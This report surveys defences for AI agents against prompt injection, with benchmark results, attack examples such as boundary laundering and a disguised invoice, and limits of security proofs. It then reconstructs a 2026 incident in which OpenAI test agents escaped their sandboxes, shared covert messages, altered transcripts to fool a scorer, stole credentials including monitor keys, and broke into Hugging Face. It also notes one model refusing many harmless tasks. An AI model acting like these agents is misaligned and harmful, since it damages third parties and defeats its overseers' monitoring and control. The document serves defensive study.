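Peters-Gill and colleagues bypassed CaMeL in a system where every agent used it. A coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

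The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their original plans because neither planning model read the database's contents. But the coordinating agent put the summary containing the planted instruction into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as requests from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the instruction and added an email to its plan.

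The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They prove that, under mild assumptions, it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if a tool returns untrusted data. To prevent it, they split each message into instructions, which the receiving planning model reads, and variables, which it can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

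On AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and protecting the messages reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. All these tests ran without policies on tool calls, the check that would protect Maria's tender document in the harder case, so they measure only the effect of separating plans from data.

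### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent that still decides its next step after each tool result. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it.

As in the older system ADEPT, combined data takes the strictest label of its parts. If R(x) and R(y) are the permitted readers of items x and y, only those in R(x) ∩ R(y) may read data derived from both. A policy can then require that only trusted data influence a consequential action and that data go only to its permitted readers.

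With labels alone, an email assistant that read a stranger's email would be blocked from sending anything for the rest of the task, because everything in its context would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, but shows the agent any result that would not make the label on its context stricter. An isolated model can read a hidden email and answer a narrow question, such as whether it contains a meeting request. A yes or no is very unlikely to carry an attacker's instruction, so the policy can let the agent act on it.

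Maria's assistant would see placeholders instead of the suppliers' text. It could have the isolated model draft the replies and save them without reading the hostile paragraph. If it opened the email in full, the policy would block it from sending the tender document.

### The same checks on an ordinary agent

Costa and colleagues also came close to directly comparing designed-in controls with added ones. They applied the same labels and policies to FIDES and to an ordinary agent that puts every tool result straight into its context. Both agents used GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

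| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded on the ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES. No attacks succeeded on either agent with checks, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged, so adding checks to the ordinary agent was enough to stop these attacks. The FIDES redesign mainly made the protected agent more useful, by 8 points on average with GPT-4o and 16 with the reasoning model o1.

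The travel tasks were the exception. The policies allowed many travel tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted data, so the ordinary agent did no worse under them, and GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

This test has two important limits. The ordinary agent was a research prototype, and the researchers had wrapped its tools in code that labelled their results, which takes much more work than buying a filter. They also labelled every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so the labels could not miss any of them. A real firm would have to decide which data to trust without knowing where attackers would put their text.

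Neither Costa and colleagues nor the other researchers who tested these designs compared a control added to an agent already in use with the same control built into an identical agent from the start, so their experiments compare built-in and added controls only indirectly. They counted successful attacks and completed tasks, so their results do not show whether anyone would notice a failure sooner with built-in controls.

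### Six patterns for less general agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to prevent untrusted input from triggering a consequential action once an agent has read it. These include the methods behind CaMeL.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
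| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
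| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | The text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program before any outside data arrives, as in CaMeL | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context before the agent writes its answer | The first step, such as a database search |

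The researchers apply these patterns to ten kinds of agent. For an email and calendar assistant, they consider a fixed plan, a dual model or a program. Any of these would have kept the tender document out of Maria's original task, because drafting replies does not require searching the shared drive. With a fixed plan, however, the attacker could still change the text of the drafts. The ten cases are worked designs, so they include no measured success rates.

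### Designed-in and added defences on the same benchmarks

The share of tasks CaMeL completes varies greatly between tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the original result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a re-run of the whole benchmark in which no attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

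*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against adaptive attacks. A language model rewrote the hostile text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The tests covered three of AgentDojo's four task groups and, for every defence except CaMeL, a harder benchmark called *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026). AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Some of its outside text contains useful instructions that the agent should follow.

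In the table, "standard" attacks use the benchmark's fixed text, and "adapted" attacks use text rewritten to get past defences. The figures in brackets are for the same agent without the defence.

| Defence | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, standard / adapted | Ordinary tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with protected messages | AgentDojo for teams, five models | 0% / – | On AssetOpsBench, 24.8 points fewer | Fuller tool descriptions |
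| CaMeL, original test | AgentDojo, o3 | 0% / – | 77% (84%), under attack | 2.8 times the input tokens, 2.7 times the output |
| CaMeL, re-run in *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 0% / – | 29.9% | – |
| CaMeL, re-run by Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 1% / under 1% | 40.4% (70.2%) | – |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0% / – | 50.0% (84.3%) | Calls to an isolated model |
| FIDES's checks on an ordinary agent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0% / – | 41.9% (84.3%) | Labels on all tool results |
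| DRIFT, a planned list of calls and a judge model | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.5% | 45.6% (70.2%) | A model call at each step |
| PIGuard, an input filter | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0% / 8.2% | 54.4% (89.5%) | A filter check on each tool result |
| Progent, rules for tool calls | AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% / 2.6% (25.8% standard) | 27.1% (45.2%), under attack | About 15 times as many model calls |
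| None | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% / 59.1% | 46.7% | None |
| Warning prompt | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 37.5% / 51.1% | 40.0% | A few extra words |
| PIGuard | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 6.6% / 14.8% | 25.0% | As above |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 3.6% / 7.7% | 18.3% | As above |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 15.2% / 12.7% | 6.7% | As above |
| ROPE, checks on where sensitive values came from | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 2.1% / 2.9% | 43.3% | A check on each sensitive value |
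| CaMeL | AgentDyn, every model tested | 0% / – | 0% | – |

Rows with different models cannot be ranked fairly against each other. On Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without a defence, so a low success rate with a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. The AgentDyn rows with GPT-4o-mini are easier to compare, although that model is old.

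CaMeL achieved its 77% completion rate with a strong reasoning model. Its planning model has to write a program that handles a tool's results before it sees any, so it also needs an exact description of what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues could not get reasonable results until they added such descriptions. The re-runs also adapted the original software to other test systems, which may have caused some tasks to fail. Several of the testers have rival designs. *SecureClaw* compares CaMeL with its own system, and Ma also led the work on ROPE.

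### Why a filter misses the false bill

The adapted attacks weakened filters the most. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The standard attack added a message to the file that was obviously addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removed it. The adapted version looked like an ordinary invoice with a notice that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

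A policy that accepts account numbers only from the user would block this payment however the attacker worded the bill. It would also block payment of a genuine bill, because that account number comes from a file too. The agent must then ask the user to approve the payment or leave the task unfinished. Costa and colleagues found that many of FIDES's failures in banking came from tasks like this, where the user wanted the agent to follow instructions in a file.

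Attacks succeed most often when the user lets outside text determine the agent's action, for instance by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request on the three main models. On many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data, which prevents the agent from carrying out the attack but often also from completing the task.

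### What "provable" security covers

A security proof for an agent like CaMeL assumes that the labels and policies are correct and that the interpreter enforces them. Under those conditions, outside text cannot add a tool call to the agent's plan or cause a data transfer that the policy forbids. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which cannot be guaranteed by a detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks. But the proof does not cover several ways in which Maria's firm could still be harmed.

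The labels may be wrong. These designs generally trust what the user types, so if Maria pastes a stranger's text into her request, the planning model treats it as hers. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A policy can also be too permissive. If it lets the assistant send any document to any supplier, the proof does not rule out sending a document to the wrong one.

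An attacker can also deceive people without triggering a forbidden action. A hostile email can make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, and Maria may act on it. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly excluded such text-only attacks from CaMeL's goals. Outside data can also determine which of the branches already in a plan runs.

When a policy would block a legitimate task, the system can ask the user for approval, but a tired user may approve everything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an agent designed to reduce these requests by taking its policies into account when it plans. It completed more tasks with less human approval than earlier designs that enforced the same policies but did not use them in planning. The remaining requests still depend on the user's judgement.

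The enforcing software can also leak information. Suppose a program sends one message if a salary is above a certain level and two if it is below. An outsider who counts the messages can learn whether the salary is above that level, even though no message contains it. FIDES's guarantee does not cover such indirect leaks. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two in their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker triggered. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, whose handling of errors and data types makes it hard to check in advance where information can flow.

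*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake cookie banner and an attack that altered pixels on the screen each got past the added checks on what the agent saw. The CaMeL version's extra tokens came to 1.88 times the undefended agent's total use. The FIDES version's came to 29.6 times that total, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

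Finally, the proofs concern manipulation by outsiders. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misunderstand a user or make an unnecessary tool call even when all its data is trustworthy. If Maria's assistant misread her request and planned to send the tender document to the wrong client, CaMeL would run the plan unless a policy forbade that recipient. Such a policy can prevent some unauthorised actions even when there is no attacker, but separating the plan from outside data does not protect against a bad plan.

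### The cost in usefulness

Critics object that these designs protect an agent by stopping it from doing much of its job. The clearest support for this is that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. *DRIFT* (2025) attributes this result to CaMeL's difficulty with open-ended tasks, in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Li led the work on both AgentDyn and DRIFT, a competing defence, but the explanation is plausible. If Maria asks her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email says, nobody can write the full plan before reading the email.

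Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so developers should build agents for narrower tasks. That advice is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about orders, but it doesn't help a firm that bought an assistant to handle a wide range of tasks.

Other researchers expect these restrictions to reduce performance less as models improve, and some evidence supports this. FIDES performed better with a stronger reasoning model, and in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, CaMeL reduced the performance of the two strongest models by less than the average. The trend was uneven, and new models can introduce other problems. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack. Better models can write better plans, but they still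 cannot base those plans on information that the design hides from them.

Added defences also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. PIGuard lowered DeepSeek-v4-Pro's task completion on AgentDojo by 35 points because it removed harmless text along with attacks. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed almost no tasks with Progent, while ROPE lowered its task completion by only 3.4 points. ROPE's result suggests that a defence can check where sensitive values came from without making the agent useless, though an independent team should repeat the test.

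### Fitting the restrictions to existing products

A second objection is that few firms can use these designs with their existing agents. Narisetty and colleagues classify the best-known systems by whether an operator can attach them to an unmodified agent. CaMeL requires rewriting the agent, FIDES requires replacing the agent's planner, and a dual-model design requires rebuilding the system.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* replies that a firm does not need to retrain or even inspect the language model, so the design works with a model that another company hosts. Peters-Gill and colleagues regard writing the fuller tool descriptions as a modest, one-time task for a developer. Both replies are fair, but they concern the model and its tools. The firm would still need access to the software that runs the agent, which a customer of a finished product usually doesn't have.

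Narisetty and colleagues think the objection is outdated for restrictions on tool calls, because some systems work without changes to the agent. Progent, for example, can run as a separate gateway with rules for which tools and arguments the task allows. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated the study three times. With Progent, the success rate of standard attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that presented the harmful action as routine and already approved succeeded 2.6% of the time, possibly because the softer wording also persuaded the agent less often.

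The test covered only eight user tasks in each of three groups, and no office attack succeeded even without Progent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind, and their paper has not passed peer review. Still, the result shows that an operator can add a useful restriction late, although the agent then completes considerably fewer tasks and needs considerably more model calls.

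A gateway like Progent's could have stopped the leak at Maria's firm with a rule against sending attachments to unfamiliar addresses. But it could not have applied CaMeL's check on where the address came from, because the tool call contains the address without indicating whether the model got it from Maria's request or from the hostile email. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether anyone can add this source tracking to an existing agent without access to the model's internal workings.

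## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: what was noticed and when

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and went far beyond what it permitted. No outsider manipulated them, but they influenced one another through messages that OpenAI had not intended them to exchange. Both companies later published timelines detailed enough to calculate, in days and hours, how long the agents' actions went unnoticed, which laboratory experiments rarely allow.

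### Why the agents left their test

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working attack. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards during the test to measure its models' full abilities. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. The research model drove most of the attack.

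Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. But all the sandboxes could fetch software packages from one shared server, which ran Artifactory. Agents discovered they could leave notes for each other on this server, and they came to use it as a message board.

Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

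METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable.

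The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. They therefore attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could evade it. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

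Reading the message board affected an agent much as a prompt injection does, because text that it found while working changed what it did next. OpenAI names these messages as one of three causes, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. The case does not count as compromise, because the senders were other agents in OpenAI's own tests, but a filter that treats only outside text as untrusted would be of little use against messages stored on an internal server.

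### Three months of warnings

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report. All times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | An agent writes the first known file to the shared package server |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; an internal team observes message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain administrator rights on the server |
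| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 4 July, late | The server fails under the agents' activity |
| 5 July, 19:50 | During the repair, responders notice unusual activity and open a security incident; they find that someone has administrator-level control of the server |
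| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's systems disclose internal data to the agents for the first time |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises the alert that leads to recognition |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to the break-in at Hugging Face |

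Several different delays can be calculated from these dates.

| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees disallowed internet access | Alert of 19 July | 54 days |
| Port-sweep alert | Alert of 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents obtain administrator rights | Responders open an incident | 8 days 23 hours 35 minutes |
| Agents reach the internet again | Alert of 19 July | 11 days 11 hours 57 minutes |
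| Hugging Face's systems first disclose data | Alert of 19 July | 8 days 7 hours 25 minutes |
| Alert of 19 July | Responders begin to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The 54 days run from when a team at OpenAI saw in May that agents were reaching the internet against the rules to the alert that finally made the company act against the agents themselves. This is not strictly a detection time, because the team noticed the May activity at about the time it happened. The period also covers separate events, since the agents in May belonged to different runs from those that attacked Hugging Face. Some of the May agents had used access tokens that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, but OpenAI has no evidence connecting that episode to the July break-in.

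In the July attack, the agents' unauthorised activity continued for a best estimate of about 11.5 days after they regained internet access before OpenAI received a useful alert. Detection took slightly longer because responders did not yet know what the alert meant. They traced the activity to ExploitGym on 19 July and to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, at least 12 days after the agents regained internet access.

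The server takeover in June shows that an alert does not always lead to prompt detection. The port-sweep alert came within about a day of the agents obtaining administrator rights. Staff investigated, but nobody found the takeover until eight days later, after an outage. The agents' heavy use of the server caused that outage, and without it the takeover might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

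The alert at 12:03 was for unusual calls to OpenAI's identity systems, which control access. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a central store. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. At 15:59, agents gained full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account on the package server. An agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

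Those sensor credentials are a real example of the danger behind Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about separate keys. Putting a monitor on a separate account offers much less protection if an agent can reach the store that holds the monitor's credentials.

The agents also benefited from material that earlier agents had left behind. A different unreleased model recovered a signing key and code from a part of the server that anyone could read, and used them to make itself an administrator again. Nobody had planted this material in the agent's memory, but it had a similar effect because it gave a later run abilities that run would otherwise have had to develop.

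Containment took much longer than the first 5 hours 34 minutes. In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, they blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that all work with the unreleased model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Containment took between about one day, measured from the 19 July alert to the block on ExploitGym, and 32 days, measured from the 27 June alert to the last shutdown.

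The agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems set off the July alert. OpenAI describes these actions as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Without them, OpenAI might not have noticed the break-in until Hugging Face traced it. Hugging Face's investigators already had the name of OpenAI's package server in their evidence.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI contacted it again on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among its own agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that its agents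 were responsible.

Four days later, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI had noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. The technical report confirms the order of the main events. The article also cites a single unnamed person as saying that monitoring systems were disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link between those cases and this incident.

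### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face responded sooner than OpenAI, although it had far less information about the cause. Its systems first exposed data at 04:38 on Saturday, 11 July. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, 13 July, after the security team had cut the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face must therefore have recognised an intrusion within 2 days 9 hours 36 minutes of the first exposure. OpenAI received its own alert almost six days later.

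That was still long enough for the agents to go from running code on a single machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines, which OpenAI says took them under 13 hours. They downloaded private source code and collected passwords and keys for several internal services. In Schneier's excerpt, Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to cybersecurity tests.

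Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, credits the detection to a language model that sorts security signals and to the correlation of several of these signals. Hugging Face's longer *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dated 27 July, traces the attack and explains how the company used an open model to investigate it. Two summaries of it agree that the system did not raise the alert's priority as it should have, but they disagree about why. noze attributes the failure to a lack of correlation between signals from different tools. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reports that the tools had correlated the signals but failed to mark the result as critical and page the on-call team. Hatagale's version fits the 16 July disclosure better, since that also says signals were correlated.

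The attack began on a weekend, which may have made the failure to page someone more harmful. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone "in minutes, any day of the week". It also closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its rules on which programs may run.

The volume of activity made the intrusion hard to understand even after staff knew about it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. These include the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Only about two and a half of the four and a half days involved Hugging Face's systems. Hatagale counts 56 actions that moved stolen data out, about 0.3% of the total. Thousands of failed attempts were mixed in with the few that succeeded, so a person reading the log in order would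 have needed a long time to find the important actions.

Much of the record came from outside Hugging Face's own logs. The agents had controlled the attack from a sandbox belonging to another company's customer, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. The rest were encrypted in the logs, and investigators could read them only after working out the agents' key.

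Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with commercial language models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attacks. The company then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. An operator can prepare for such a delay by testing a suitable model before an incident.

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes the company's conclusion that agents increase the number of routes an attacker can try and the amount of evidence defenders must interpret. Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded attack against a company's detectors and counting the actions that pass before a detector raises an alert. Counting actions would make detectors easier to compare than measuring time, since an hour can contain ten actions or several hundred, but it would not show how long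 people take to respond.

### Visibility, escalation and isolation

Some of the agents' behaviour was hard for OpenAI's staff to see. Many agents shared a credential for the package server, so the credential alone did not identify which one had acted. The agents could create the first message board without breaking in, because they already had permission to write files. After OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, agents hid their messages in directory names. A security tool looking for intruders could easily mistake either kind of message for ordinary use of the server.

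The agents' written reasoning would have been much clearer evidence. OpenAI had programs that scanned such reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had concentrated them on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests, where its most capable agents were working with the fewest safeguards.

Other failures happened after people had seen the evidence. In May, an internal team knew about the message board and the disallowed internet access. On 27 June, responders correctly found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they advised against stopping the run. As of 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Better sensors would not have corrected this, because others at the company already had the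 information these leaders lacked.

The response on 5 July was quick by comparison. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and brought a rebuilt server online within five and a half hours of opening the incident. It told the server's developer about the flaw the next day. But responders treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. They repaired it and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, although the agents' tendency to look for ways out had not changed.

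Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from later runs and used a different flaw in the server. Stopping it might have led to a wider investigation and kept the next tests from starting, but OpenAI could also have stopped one run, fixed one flaw and continued as it did in July. OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

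OpenAI had designed isolation in from the start, so it failed for a different reason. On 9 July, the network controls blocked an agent's attempt to contact the internet directly. The agent then used the package server, which was allowed to contact outside addresses, to make the connection. This made the server a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure to separate systems. The sandboxes were isolated from each other, but every agent could reach one server that had network access. OpenAI replies, in effect, that some research tasks needed software packages and that its controls balanced security with usefulness based on the threats it knew about. This explains why the server was there, but not why agents trained to find vulnerabilities shared it with other research work. Horatau's criticism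 on that point is persuasive.

A single exit makes an agent easier to monitor only if the agent cannot take control of that exit. Agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server, which was not a monitor and lacked the protection from tampering that Anderson required of one.

OpenAI's first repairs also failed. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it were unsuccessful, but agents were on the internet again less than two days after the rebuild. On 20 July, OpenAI cut off the agents' access to the server, and it later removed the server from that environment. The company now requires high-risk agents to run in separate virtual machines and places two independent layers of network controls around them.

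Some of the problem was in the models. Willison dates the start of the persistent model's training to 11 June, by which time agents were already leaving messages on the server. OpenAI later found that more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had increased sharply during one of the training runs behind this model. The company deleted the messages after the outage, but within days agents had built a new message board.

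Isolation also failed at Hugging Face. According to noze, an old configuration error meant that one stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several internal groups of machines. The agents also obtained permission to change source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages were intact.

### Would the present monitoring have caught it?

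OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring of written reasoning had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July, over nine days earlier than the alert that staff acted on. The agents would already have been on the internet for up to two days, but they would not have taken data from Hugging Face's systems.

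The claim is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. In a transcript that METR quotes, one of them reacted to finding the message board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". According to OpenAI, the models were also explicit about trying to deceive the automated scorer. A program that read their reasoning should have found plenty to flag. By contrast, most of the hijacked agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments complied without any written sign of hesitation.

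The claim is still OpenAI's own retrospective assessment. OpenAI had studied these transcripts closely before publishing it, and acknowledges that hindsight had improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. A monitor that finds a known incident may do worse on the next one. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside METR's investigation and it did not see the company's report before publication.

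OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. Agents in training often look for shortcuts, and a monitor must distinguish a harmless one from an attempt to leave the sandbox. With tens of thousands of agents in a test, wrongly flagging even 1% would produce hundreds of false alerts. OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for the most severe alerts, which should reduce the burden, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much without figures.

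METR found that agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful alterations. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different copies of the record. METR and OpenAI both describe the alterations as aimed at the automated scorer, so the agents were not necessarily trying to deceive security staff. But the same method could hide an action from a monitor that could see only the altered copy.

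OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but extended them to research training and tests only afterwards. If OpenAI's claim is correct, it is evidence that a monitor added later can work well. OpenAI could test the monitor on the old attack only because it had kept records of the agents' reasoning and actions. This supports the argument from design for recording detailed logs from the start and improving the detectors later.

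OpenAI already had other controls in its commercial products. In one, a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, this control would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the transcripts OpenAI tested. In another experiment, the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding agent reduced attempts to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the level under simpler research instructions. These results also come from OpenAI alone. OpenAI had deliberately left such safeguards out of the research environment to measure what the models could do, and the results suggest that this was partly why that environment was more dangerous.

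### The 30-minute goal

OpenAI's monitors now notify security and research staff of concerning activity, with a goal of 30 minutes from detection. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The second rule could matter more than the first because it changes the default after an alert from continuing the test to pausing it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and understood much of what was happening, but concluded that the run could continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which it was not.

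If the two limits had applied on 19 July, they would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour after the alert and 1 hour 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that the rules cover alerts from the cybersecurity tool as well as from the programs that read the agents' reasoning, and that staff could have stopped the runs quickly. When OpenAI published its plan, it was still developing tools to halt tests across the company and to end them automatically if nobody answered a page.

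Even an hour gives these agents time for hundreds of actions. On 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. At that rate, agents would complete about 160 actions before a notification at 30 minutes and about 320 before a pause at the end of the hour. The goal is also measured from when a monitor surfaces the activity, so it does not limit how long the activity may continue before then.

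Whoever is paged also needs the authority to act. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause a run or approve resuming it. An early Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, described by a co-author in SANS's *SEC536*, similarly discusses naming a human owner for each agent and granting shutdown authority in advance. The incident also led Anthropic to review its own tests.

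OpenAI's report sets the 30 minutes as a target but gives no figures on how often staff meet it. To assess the new arrangements, an outsider would need the times of real alerts, notifications and pauses, and the number of false alarms. Unannounced drills could provide some of these figures without another break-in.

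## Other incidents and how long each went unnoticed

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, several organisations checked whether their own agents had done anything similar. Anthropic found attacks that were months old. OpenAI found that one of its agents had entered an Australian government website in June. Both companies already had records of these attacks, and the first victims they contacted had not noticed them.

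### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

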